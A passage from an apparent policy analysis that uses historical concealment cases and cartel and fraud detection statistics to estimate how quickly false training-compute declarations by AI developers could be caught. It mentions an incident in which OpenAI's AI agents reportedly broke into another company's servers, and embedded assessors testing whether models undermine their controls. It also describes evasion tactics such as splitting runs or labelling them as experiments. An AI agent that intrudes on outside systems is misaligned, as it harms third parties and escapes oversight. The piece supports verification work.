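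Most of this programme broke no treaty duty, because South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in July 1991. Its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September, ten days after the country had finished melting down the bombs' uranium and returning it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. The corporation's head, Stumpf (1995), argues that South Africa had to declare its nuclear material but not what the material had been used for. He had an interest in arguing this, because he chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, but the treaty does apply only from the date a country joins. The case therefore has no concealment period, but it is useful as evidence of how well inspectors can reconstruct a finished programme.

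Foreign governments had suspected South Africa for years. In 1977 the superpowers discovered preparations for an underground test in the Kalahari, apparently from satellite images, and South Africa abandoned the site under diplomatic pressure. A 1983 American intelligence report dated the weapons programme to 1973, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

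De Klerk ordered a study on dismantling the weapons soon after taking office in September 1989. By then the threat from Cuban troops in Angola was receding, and joining the treaty was likely to improve South Africa's standing abroad. The government kept the bombs secret for 20 months after it joined. Stumpf said the government feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, according to a report reproduced by France Génocide Tutsi, an online archive.

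In the meantime, inspectors came very close to the evidence. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes a visit to a corrugated metal building at the Kalahari site, which South African officials said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples and correctly found no evidence of nuclear testing, since South Africa had never carried out a test there. But Stumpf writes that in 1987 South Africa had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the two test shafts, and this may have been the same building.

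The inspectors might have uncovered South Africa's nuclear weapons programme even without its disclosure. The country had declared several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Demetrius Perricos, the chief inspector, recalls in PNNL's oral history *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that this was too much to explain as fuel for the country's research reactor. He was speaking years later, but inspectors could have made the same argument at the time.

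### Checking the declared history

To check whether South Africa had kept any bomb material back, the inspectors started with a material balance of the uranium-235 at the plant that had made the material. Far more uranium-235 had gone into the waste than into the bomb material, and the plant had never measured the waste carefully. In a hypothetical case, a plant processes a hundred tonnes of natural uranium, which contain about 710 kg of uranium-235. If 250 kg ended up in the product and 460 kg in the waste, a 6% error in measuring the waste would come to about 28 kg, more than the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb. The inspectors' first calculation for the South African plant showed a discrepancy, which shrank after they studied the plant's history in more detail.

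They also recalculated the plant's output by going through thousands of operating records, including electricity use and shutdowns, and recreating 15 years of operation with hand calculators. Their result matched the declaration to within about one bomb's worth of material. Outside laboratories dated the ink and paper of sample pages to check for forgery. One inspector also noticed the log keepers' personal quirks, which he thought would be very hard to fake.

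The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that after de Klerk's announcement, inspectors also traced the uranium from the enrichment plant to the bomb makers and back. They matched serial numbers on surviving bomb parts to the log books for each weapon. South Africa gave them access to every place they asked to see, but according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, 2010 was the first year for which the IAEA concluded that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

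### Political timing and surviving records

The timing of these disclosures is a poor measure of how good the monitoring was. If the Soviet Union had collapsed ten years earlier, the whaling might have stayed hidden for 35 years rather than 45, with the same rules and observers. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, its enrichment programme might have stayed hidden longer, even though the IAEA's inspections would have been no worse. The dates show only that no other channel had fully exposed the activity by then.

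How much investigators can learn afterwards depends on which records survive. True catches of sperm whales in the North Pacific are missing for three years, so researchers added an estimated 4,000 animals to the total. South Africa destroyed most of its weapons documents in the week before de Klerk's speech, and it had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it supplied to the weapons programme. The IAEA sensibly recommended destroying the remaining design records after three months, since they could help someone else build a bomb, but this meant that nobody could repeat the check.

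The enrichment plant's records survived partly by luck. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep its records for only five years. If South Africa had kept no more than that, the inspectors who arrived in late 1991 would have had no records from before late 1986, and so none for almost nine of the 12 years in which the plant made highly enriched uranium.

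## How long concealment lasted across the cases

Concealment in the earlier cases lasted from two to 45 years. This table lists 12 cases from longest to shortest and marks estimated or disputed dates with a dagger.

| Case | Domain | Start | First outside evidence | Admission or finding | Channel | Concealment period | Confirmation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | Catch limits | November 1948 | 1993† | 1993 | Collapse and disclosure | 45 years | None |
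| Southern bluefin tuna | Catch limits | About 1989† | 2005 | 2006, in part | Accounts | 16 years | 1 year |
| Biopreparat | Germ weapons | March 1975 | October 1989† | Early 1992 | Defector | 14½ years | Just over 2 years |
| Iraq, nuclear | Nuclear weapons | Late 1981 | Mid-1991 | July 1991 | Defeat, then a defector | 9½ years | 1 month |
| Madoff | Investor fraud | Early 1990s† | May 2000 | December 2008 | Accounts | 8 years or more | 8½ years |
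| CFC-11 | Banned gas | About 2012† | May 2018 | 2018, in part | Physical traces | 5–6 years | Months |
| Volkswagen | Car emissions | Start of 2009 | March 2014 | August–September 2015 | Outside investigators | 5 years | 17 months |
| Russia's 9M729 | Banned missile | 2008† | By 2013 | None | Intelligence | At most 5 years | Never confirmed |
| Iraq, biological | Germ weapons | April 1991 | Autumn 1994 | July 1995 | Accounts | 3½ years | 9 months |
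| Krasnoyarsk radar | Missile defence | About 1980† | 1983 | October 1989 | Physical traces | 3 years | 6 years |
| North Korea | Plutonium | 1989 | July 1992 | April 1993 | Physical traces | 3 years | 9 months |
| Natanz | Uranium enrichment | 2000† | August 2002† | February 2003 | Outside investigators | 2 years | 6 months |

Some of these periods depend heavily on which evidence counts as discovery. If the Sverdlovsk reports and the mislabelled whale tags count, concealment would shorten to five years for Biopreparat and 17 for the whaling. Natanz remains a borderline violation.

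The mean concealment period across these cases is about ten years, or less than seven without the whaling, and the median is about five. The cases were selected, so they can't support a precise average. They are well documented and illustrate different detection channels, but they aren't necessarily typical. Violations that inspectors catch within weeks are rarely written about at length, so the set probably underrepresents short concealments.

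The confirmation lags were mostly shorter. Confirmation took at most slightly over two years in all of the 11 confirmed cases except Krasnoyarsk and Madoff.

### Yearly rates from cartels

A cartel is a group of competing firms that secretly agree to fix prices, divide up customers or rig bids. Competition authorities have convicted hundreds of cartels and usually recorded when each began and ended, so researchers can estimate yearly rates from much larger samples. Unlike a company that files false reports, a cartel depends on several firms keeping the secret, and the agreement can collapse without any outsider noticing.

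Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that American authorities had at most a 13–17% chance of indicting a given price-fixing conspiracy in any year. They used 184 cases from 1961 to 1988. Their model assumes that new cartels form at random at a steady rate, and that every cartel has the same chance of ending in any year, however old it is. If cartels end at a rate of λ per year, the share still running after *t* years is

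e^(−λ*t*),

and the average duration is 1/λ years. The researchers look for the λ that best fits the durations of the convicted cartels. Many short cartels and few long ones suggest a high rate.

*Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) applied the same method to 70 Spanish cartels and estimated a 10.7% chance of detection per year. The cartels lasted 9.4 years on average, and 1/9.4 is almost the same, at 10.6%. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) estimated about 13% for the European Union.

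Other studies have measured how long cartels lasted without estimating a yearly rate of discovery. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers international cartels, and *The Determinants of Cartel Duration in Brazil* (Burnier da Silveira, 2025) covers every cartel that Brazil's competition authority had punished by the end of 2022.

| Sample | Cartels | Average duration | Estimated yearly rate |
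|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1961–88 (Bryant and Eckard) | 184 | 5.2–7.3 years | 13–17% |
| European Union, 1969–2007 (Combe and colleagues) | 86 | 7.5–7.8 years | About 13% |
| International cartels convicted since 1990 (Levenstein and Suslow) | 81 | 8.1 years | – |
| Spain, 2011–18 (García-Verdugo and colleagues) | 70 | 9.4 years | 10.7% |
| Brazil, 1999–2022 (Burnier da Silveira) | 120 | 4.1 years | – |

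Some averages are ranges because a case file may give only the year a cartel began, so researchers calculate one duration from 1 January and another from 31 December. The cartel may have started even earlier, since authorities can date it only from the oldest evidence they find or from a date they negotiate with the defendants.

If the yearly chance of discovery is *r*, the share of cartels caught within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*:

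| Yearly chance | Half caught within | Caught within 6 months | Caught within 5 years | Caught within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 2.5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 5.1% | 41% | 65% |
| 15% | 4.3 years | 7.8% | 56% | 80% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 10.6% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 1 year | 29% | 97% | 99.9% |

If a concealed activity has a 15% chance of being discovered each year, the median time to discovery is 4.3 years. Authorities catch only 7.8% of cases within six months, which is about the longest that a full AI training run usually takes. An even chance of discovery within six months would require a yearly rate of 75%. The 12-month median for workplace fraud corresponds to only 50% a year.

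These figures apply only to cartels that authorities eventually caught. Suppose 100 cartels form, and 50 of them have a 15% yearly chance of discovery while the other 50 are never discovered. A researcher who studied the convicted cartels would correctly find a median time to discovery of 4.3 years. But after 4.3 years the authorities would have caught only 25 of the 100, and after six months only about four. Combe and colleagues therefore describe the American estimate as the chance of detection "conditional on being detected".

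### What the Brazilian durations measure

The Brazilian cartels lasted from one month to 22 years. The mean was 4.1 years but the median was one year, and about a fifth lasted less than three months. Bryant and Eckard's model fits these cases badly because it assumes that cartels end at a constant rate, which would make the median about 70% of the mean, or 2.8 years.

Burnier da Silveira found that 31% of the cartels lasted at least five years, 12% at least ten and 4% at least 15. About half ended within a year. The rest ended at roughly 11% a year over the next four years and 18% a year over the ten after that. A single yearly rate would understate how many ended in the first year.

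The Brazilian figures, including the one-year median, measure how long the illegal conduct lasted, which may be much shorter than the time it stayed hidden. If three builders rig a tender in one month and the authority finds out five years later, the case file records a duration of one month, even though the conduct stayed hidden for five years.

The durations also depend on who supplied the evidence. Many countries run leniency programmes, which reduce or cancel the penalties for a cartel member that confesses. Brazilian cartels lasted an average of 7.7 years in cases with a leniency application, compared with 2.8 years in the rest. Burnier da Silveira suggests that a confessing company can document a cartel's early years better than an outside investigator can. The difference may also arise because many of the leniency cases involved large international cartels already under investigation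 abroad. International cartels lasted 9.5 years on average, compared with 2.2 for local ones.

Levenstein and Suslow found a similar pattern among international cartels. Those that ended because a member applied for amnesty had lasted 10.3 years on average. Tougher enforcement can also make the weakest cartels collapse first, leaving the more durable ones for the authorities to catch, so the average duration of caught cartels may rise for a while. A regulator that judged a new reward for informants by the age of the cases it uncovered could therefore wrongly conclude that the reward had failed.

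### Discovery or collapse?

A cartel can end because the authorities catch it or because its members fall out, and Bryant and Eckard's method can't separate the two. In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (2017), Harrington and Wei pointed out that the usual 15% estimates the chance of a cartel ending for either reason, which equals the chance of discovery only if cartels never collapse by themselves.

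In their model, a cartel with a yearly chance *k* of collapse and *q* of discovery survives the year with probability (1 − *k*)(1 − *q*). Each combination in the table below gives a yearly survival rate of 85%. The table assumes that a cartel has its usual chance of discovery in the year it collapses and none afterwards.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Yearly chance of collapse | Share of cartels ever caught |
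|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 67% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 7% |

All four combinations would produce the same pattern of durations among the caught cartels, so a researcher who had only those durations could not tell whether the authorities caught every cartel or one in 15. Economists have often overlooked this and used 15% as the yearly chance of getting caught, a mistake Harrington and Wei admit one of them had also made. They also criticise a court brief that used these studies to suggest that more than two-thirds of conspiracies escape detection, since that figure can't be inferred from the durations either.

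Harrington and Wei estimate that an American cartel formed between 1960 and 1985 had a 17% chance each year of collapsing or being discovered, with a likely range of 14% to 20%. The chance of discovery alone was lower by an unknown amount. García-Verdugo and colleagues explain this distinction but still list the 17% as a detection rate when they compare it with their Spanish result.

Legal cartels give some indication of how often cartels collapse without being discovered. Finland once allowed cartels, and another research team estimated that its legal manufacturing cartels had a 4% chance of ending in any year. If illegal American cartels had been equally stable, discovery would have accounted for most of the 17%. But they were probably less stable, because they couldn't meet openly and had to fear the police.

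Almost 80% of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample ended because of action by competition authorities. But the sample included only convicted cartels, which excludes any that collapsed unnoticed, so it can't show how often cartels in general end this way.

### Which cartels get caught

If every cartel had the same chances of collapse and discovery, the caught ones would be a fair sample, and their average duration would match that of all cartels. Discovery cuts a cartel's life short, but it would do so at the same rate for cartels of every age, so the sample wouldn't favour short-lived ones.

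Differences between cartels, though, can bias the sample in either direction. Suppose all cartels have a 10% chance of collapsing each year, but half are careless and have a 30% yearly chance of discovery, while the other half are careful and have a 5% chance. The careless cartels last 2.7 years on average and the careful ones 6.9, so the average for all cartels is 4.8. The authorities catch 81% of the careless cartels but only 34% of the careful ones, so the average for caught cartels is only 4.0 years.

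Now suppose that all cartels have a 10% chance of discovery each year, but half are fragile and have a 30% annual chance of collapse, while the other half are stable and have a 5% chance. The true average duration is again 4.8 years. Many fragile cartels collapse before anyone notices them, and the authorities have more years to find the stable ones. The caught cartels therefore average 5.7 years, which overstates the true average.

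Both effects probably occur at once and partly cancel out. Harrington and Wei used data on 224 American cartels, which had lasted 5.8 years on average, to estimate how large the remaining bias could be. By their estimate, this figure could overstate the average for all cartels by up to 10% or understate it by up to 15%, which puts the true average between about 5.3 and 6.8 years. Harrington told Knowledge at Wharton that he had expected a larger bias.

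This result is less reassuring than it seems, because the model largely rules out cartels that are very unlikely to collapse or be discovered. Harrington and Wei excluded them partly because they could make the average duration infinite. Regulators would worry most about these cartels, which would hardly ever appear in the data. The estimate is reasonable if hidden cartels broadly resemble known ones, but the durations of caught cartels can't show whether they do.

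A list of recent frauds or treaty violations will also make detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out schemes that are still hidden. By the end of 2026, a scheme that began in 2020 can appear in such a list only if it was uncovered within seven years. When Harrington and Wei tried their method on cartels formed between 1985 and 2004, they learned almost nothing from the data, because their records stopped in 2004 and left out too many of the long-lived cartels.

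The 12 cases have all these problems and vary much more than price-fixing cartels do. A small bias among American cartels is no reason to expect a small one among secret weapons programmes, some of which may have ended quietly and left no records.

### Catching the same firm twice

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, tried a method that biologists use to count wild animals. In its simplest form, a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish she catches have marks, about a fifth of the fish in the lake are marked, so the lake holds about 500.

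Ormosi treated each year of European cartel enforcement as a new attempt to catch firms from a pool of price-fixers. His data covered 110 cases and 492 firms, 94 of which the European Commission had caught more than once. If the Commission caught a firm in 1990 and again in 1993, the method assumes that the firm was still in the pool in 1991 and 1992 and that the Commission missed it both times. Ormosi combined many such histories to estimate the chance of being caught separately from the chance that a firm had left the pool for good, perhaps because it closed or stopped fixing prices.

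Ormosi estimated that the yearly chance of catching a cartel firm was below 20% in all but three years between 1985 and 2005, and often below 10%. According to García-Verdugo and colleagues, a later version of the study put it mostly between 10% and 20%. Ormosi summarizes his result as less than a fifth of all cartels being discovered, but these are yearly rates. A firm that faced a 15% chance every year would have a 56% chance of being caught within five years.

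Ormosi considers his estimates an upper limit, because firms that the Commission never caught were probably harder to catch than the repeat offenders. García-Verdugo and colleagues describe how the estimates could instead be too low. The method does not allow for firms that stop colluding for a while and then start again. If the firm in the example competed honestly in 1991 and 1992, the Commission missed nothing in those years, and the method would understate its detection rate. The estimates are still useful because they don't depend on how long the cartels lasted, yet they fall in much the same range as the estimates that do.

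### Arthur Andersen's former clients

The best way to estimate how much concealment goes undetected would be to search randomly chosen companies thoroughly and compare them with the rest. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, came close to such an experiment. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American listed companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Reporters and short sellers also looked harder at these companies.

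Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients, then

share normally detected = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients.

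The researchers used four measures of misconduct. The case counts below follow from their totals and ratios:

| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed through auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| All alleged securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
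| SEC accounting enforcement cases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues prefer the first two measures because new auditors were most likely to uncover that kind of misconduct. Combining the two gives a best estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. From this, they estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year, most of them without getting caught.

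They treat a third as an upper limit, since even the new auditors must have missed some frauds. About a quarter of Andersen's former clients also kept their audit partner, who had moved to another firm and may not have wanted to expose old mistakes. The Enron scandal also increased scrutiny of every company, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with when they compared the two groups on eight indicators of actual or likely misconduct for 1998–2000. A harder problem is that a nervous new auditor may have insisted on correcting accounts that another reasonable auditor would have accepted, which would inflate the second measure and make normal detection look worse than it was. The first measure is less open to this objection, but it rests on only 21 cases.

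The comparison also covers only about two years of detection. If the other two-thirds of the frauds came out later rather than staying hidden, a third in two years would mean a yearly rate of about 18%, close to the cartel estimates. Dyck and colleagues doubt that the rest came out later, because Andersen's former clients and the other companies had similar rates of exposure between 2004 and 2006. Most old frauds at Andersen's former clients were known by then, so the other companies should have had a higher rate if their old frauds were still coming out. But new frauds in both groups could have obscured the difference, so some of the missing frauds may have surfaced late.

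## Underreported compute at a declared AI developer

An AI developer that understated the compute used in a training run would be doing roughly what Volkswagen did with its emissions. The regulator would know about the company and probably about its data centres, but the reported figure would be false. To detect this, someone would need a measurement that contradicts the reported figure.

### A balance for one cluster

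Consider a developer with 100,000 H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. If the developer trains one model on all of them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the run takes

100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Now suppose the developer claims to have used only 10^26 operations. It would escape California's SB 53, which applies only above that amount, but it would gain little in Europe, where it would still be at ten times the threshold.

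An inspector who knew how many chips the company had could calculate that they were capable of three times the declared amount. At 40% utilisation, the declared run would have occupied the cluster for only 29 days, but the developer could say that it spent the other 61 on experiments, failed runs or serving its users. It could also say that the run took all 90 days because technical problems held utilisation down to 13%. Honest developers run experiments and have failures too, so the gap alone is weak evidence of underreporting.

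The normal amount of experimenting is especially hard to judge. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that developers whose researchers get more done with AI's help have a strong incentive to give them more computing to test their ideas. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles effective labour and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 46%. If research compute also doubles, the pace of progress doubles. The share of computing that goes to experiments could therefore rise quickly for innocent reasons, which would make last year's share a poor baseline for this year's.

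The calculation is better for showing that a developer stayed under a threshold than for showing that it crossed one. At the same utilisation, 30,000 H100s could perform only about 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so a developer with only those chips could not have crossed the California threshold in that time, whatever its records showed.

### Records that would close the gap

The check becomes much stronger if the developer has to account for the rest of its computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and lets outsiders verify it. The developer then has to show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a violation.

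For the cluster above, 100,000 chips over 90 days make 9 million chip-days. An inspector's balance might look like this, with invented figures for everything except the total and the declared run:

| Use | Evidence | Million chip-days |
|---|---|---|
| Total available | Chip count and dates | 9.0 |
| Declared training run | Job logs and saved copies of the model | 2.9 |
| Serving users | Usage and billing records | 2.5 |
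| Experiments and failed runs | Job logs and saved results | 1.8 |
| Repairs and idle time | Maintenance and power records | 0.5 |
| Unexplained | – | 1.3 |

At 40% utilisation, the unexplained chips could have performed 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to raise the declared run to 1.4 × 10^26. But if the figure for users has a typical error of 20% and the figure for experiments 30%, an honest developer would show a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. As at a nuclear plant, such a gap would justify more questions from the inspector but not an accusation.

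A developer hiding a large training run would probably report the compute as experiments rather than customer use, because customers have their own records of what they bought, while nobody outside the company knows how many ideas its researchers tested. Job logs could still help expose the run, because thousands of short tests look very different from one job that occupies most of the cluster for two months. The EU's documentation rules require only totals and don't list these logs.

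Logs can be forged, so an inspector needs a way to test them. One method is to take two saved copies of the model from different points in training, repeat the steps between them and check whether the result matches the later copy. This requires the developer's code and data, and therefore a computer that both sides trust not to leak them, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". Repeating the declared run doesn't detect an undeclared one, so the inspector still has to account for the remaining chip-hours.

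Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid relying on the developer's logs. Security features in the chips could record what they do, and separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all of these until research progresses substantially. A company has fewer resources than a state, but no regulator has the equipment yet. Of their six approaches, they consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the simplest and most readily available.

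### Who would know the true figure

Several groups at a developer would each know part of the truth. The engineers who ran the training would know how many chips they used and for how long, and the finance staff would know what the company paid for chips and electricity. A few lawyers or policy staff would know what the company told the regulator.

Only someone who knew both the true and the reported compute figures could recognise the lie, and there might be very few such people outside the company's leadership. Publishing the declared figures would help, because everyone who worked on a run could then compare its declared figure with what they remembered. Developers would object that competitors could learn from the published figures, so a regulator could instead require developers to show each declaration to the staff who worked on the model.

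SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against some of these people for reporting a violation of the act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but an engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster might not. That engineer would have to rely on California's general labour law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government.

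The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects more people, including contractors as well as employees. It lets them report directly to the authorities and requires an employer to prove that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report. It is less clear how much the directive would help someone fired by an American developer in San Francisco. Neither law offers rewards like those the SEC pays.

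### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three researchers, denied mishandling sensitive information in an open letter a week later.

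ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the company's statements about their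 dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

Outsiders don't have enough information to say who is right in the dispute, which was not about compute figures. Either account could still discourage an employee who knew that a compute figure was false, because in both, people lost their jobs over what they shared. METR is also a private organisation, so SB 53 does not protect an employee who tells it about a false figure. An employee would be safer going to the attorney general, who may know much less than METR about training runs.

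### Assessors inside the companies

An assessor with access to a developer's internal systems doesn't have to wait for an employee to come forward. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The six team members have company laptops and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories, including details of its models' architecture.

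METR's first results show how close such a team can get to an audit of compute. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, including data on training compute. From these data, they concluded with confidence that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

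They did not verify how Anthropic divided its computing between different uses. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check would have partly overlapped with the balance above.

Publication is another obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster, and it regards compute and training information as commercially sensitive. METR could tell readers that redactions had affected its findings, so Anthropic could not remove the evidence without readers knowing. A regulator that received the full report in confidence would see the redacted evidence.

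Access can still expose a misleading public statement. Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR compared this with a private version of the report, which expressed less certainty, and calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was not false, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The same kind of comparison would easily expose a developer that recorded 3 × 10^26 internally and declared 10^26, but not one that had falsified its internal records too.

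The assessors also depend on the company's goodwill. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Financial auditors who reveal a fraud similarly risk losing the client.

OpenAI's programme has a narrower scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors, and their assignments concern how models behave and how well the company monitors them:

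- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and plans to test its monitoring systems.
- Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce is spending six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
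- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models.

None of these assignments is an audit of training compute, but the assessors may come across evidence in their ordinary work. For example, METR will see saved copies of a model from the largest reinforcement-learning run, which might give it some idea of the run's size.

OpenAI gives each team the access it needs for its assignment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that the company's chief executive had promised. Apollo explains in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a whistleblowing engineer told Apollo the true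 size of a run and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal but not the figure.

The assessors could add compute to their work without a new kind of access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute and that embedded outsiders monitor such figures. If assessors could check the allocation against job logs, they would have most of what they need for the compute balance.

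### Estimates from outside

People outside the company can estimate training compute from the model's size and training data or from the company's spending. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters and 34 trillion tokens would need about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but developers often publish neither number. If an outsider can guess each only to within a factor of two, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.8 × 10^26 to 12 × 10^26 FLOP. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so counting all of them would make the estimate much too high.

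Estimates from spending have similar errors. Suppose a leaked budget shows that the developer spent $430 million on computing for a run. If a chip costs between $1.50 and $3 an hour and utilisation is between 30% and 50%, that money would buy 1.5 × 10^26 to 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The whole range is above the declared 10^26 FLOP, so a good leak could be strong evidence. But the estimate assumes that all the money went to that one run, which the developer would deny.

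A model's abilities provide another clue, since more training compute usually produces a better model. But algorithms also improve, and Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. A developer that understated its compute threefold would therefore look about a year ahead of its rivals in efficiency, which competitors might find suspicious.

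Cloud companies could give a regulator much better information. Seferis and Fist consider how a developer might divide a training run between accounts or providers so that no part reaches the reporting threshold. Banks look for a similar tactic when customers split large cash payments. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much data moves between the chips. In the proposed system, they would tell a central body about any job that might be training. That body would add up each customer's jobs and flag the customer for inspection if the total was too high. The first screen could start at a hundredth of the legal threshold to catch the parts of a divided run.

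Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can add activity but can't reduce the computing it needs. They prefer false alarms to missed runs, which seems reasonable when only a few customers can afford training on this scale. But their case rests on reasoning, and they did not test the system on real records. The system would also need every major provider to verify its customers and share data, across countries that may not cooperate. They acknowledge that it could fail if developers learned to train the parts of a large model almost independently. And a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to keep the records.

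### Catching it while it matters

Seferis and Fist put a typical training run at about 100 days, close to the 90 in the example. If a regulator wants a 90% chance of discovering a false figure within six months, and the chance *m* is the same every month, then

1 − (1 − *m*)^6 = 0.9, so *m* = 1 − 0.1^(1/6) ≈ 32%.

To have the same chance before a 90-day run ended, it would need a monthly rate of 54%. The earlier evidence suggests much lower rates, if each median is converted to a constant monthly chance:

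| Evidence | Monthly rate | Caught within 3 months | Caught within 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 historical cases (median about 5 years) | 1.1% | 3% | 7% |
| Cartels (15% a year) | 1.3% | 4% | 8% |
| Frauds at large US companies (median 14 months) | 4.8% | 14% | 26% |
| Workplace fraud (median 12 months) | 5.6% | 16% | 29% |
| Workplace fraud found by automated monitoring (median 7 months) | 9.4% | 26% | 45% |
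| Needed for 90% within 6 months | 32% | 68% | 90% |

Even these rates are too optimistic, because they come from cases that somebody eventually caught.

Voluntary reports from employees are unlikely to provide a 32% chance of detection each month, which is equivalent to about 90% over six months. If 50 people knew that a figure was false and each had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of a report within six months would be 22%. For that chance to reach 90%, each person's yearly chance would have to be almost 9%, or about 460 people would have to know, each with a 1% chance.

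Interviews could work faster, because the inspector chooses when they happen. If ten people knew the truth and each had a 20% chance of revealing it when asked, an inspector who interviewed all ten would have an 89% chance of finding out. That assumes they decide independently. If the same company lawyer had prepared all ten, the chance could be much closer to 20%.

Regular audits would have the same advantage. Two audits in six months, each with a 68% chance of catching the false figure, would together give the regulator its 90% chance. The METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, so an audit that long could fit inside a single training run. Nobody knows whether a compute audit would catch 68% of false figures. Financial auditors miss most frauds despite visiting companies every year, but they have to check a whole business, while a compute auditor would only have to trace what a known set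 of chips did. Automatic reports from cloud companies could be even faster, flagging a run before it finished.

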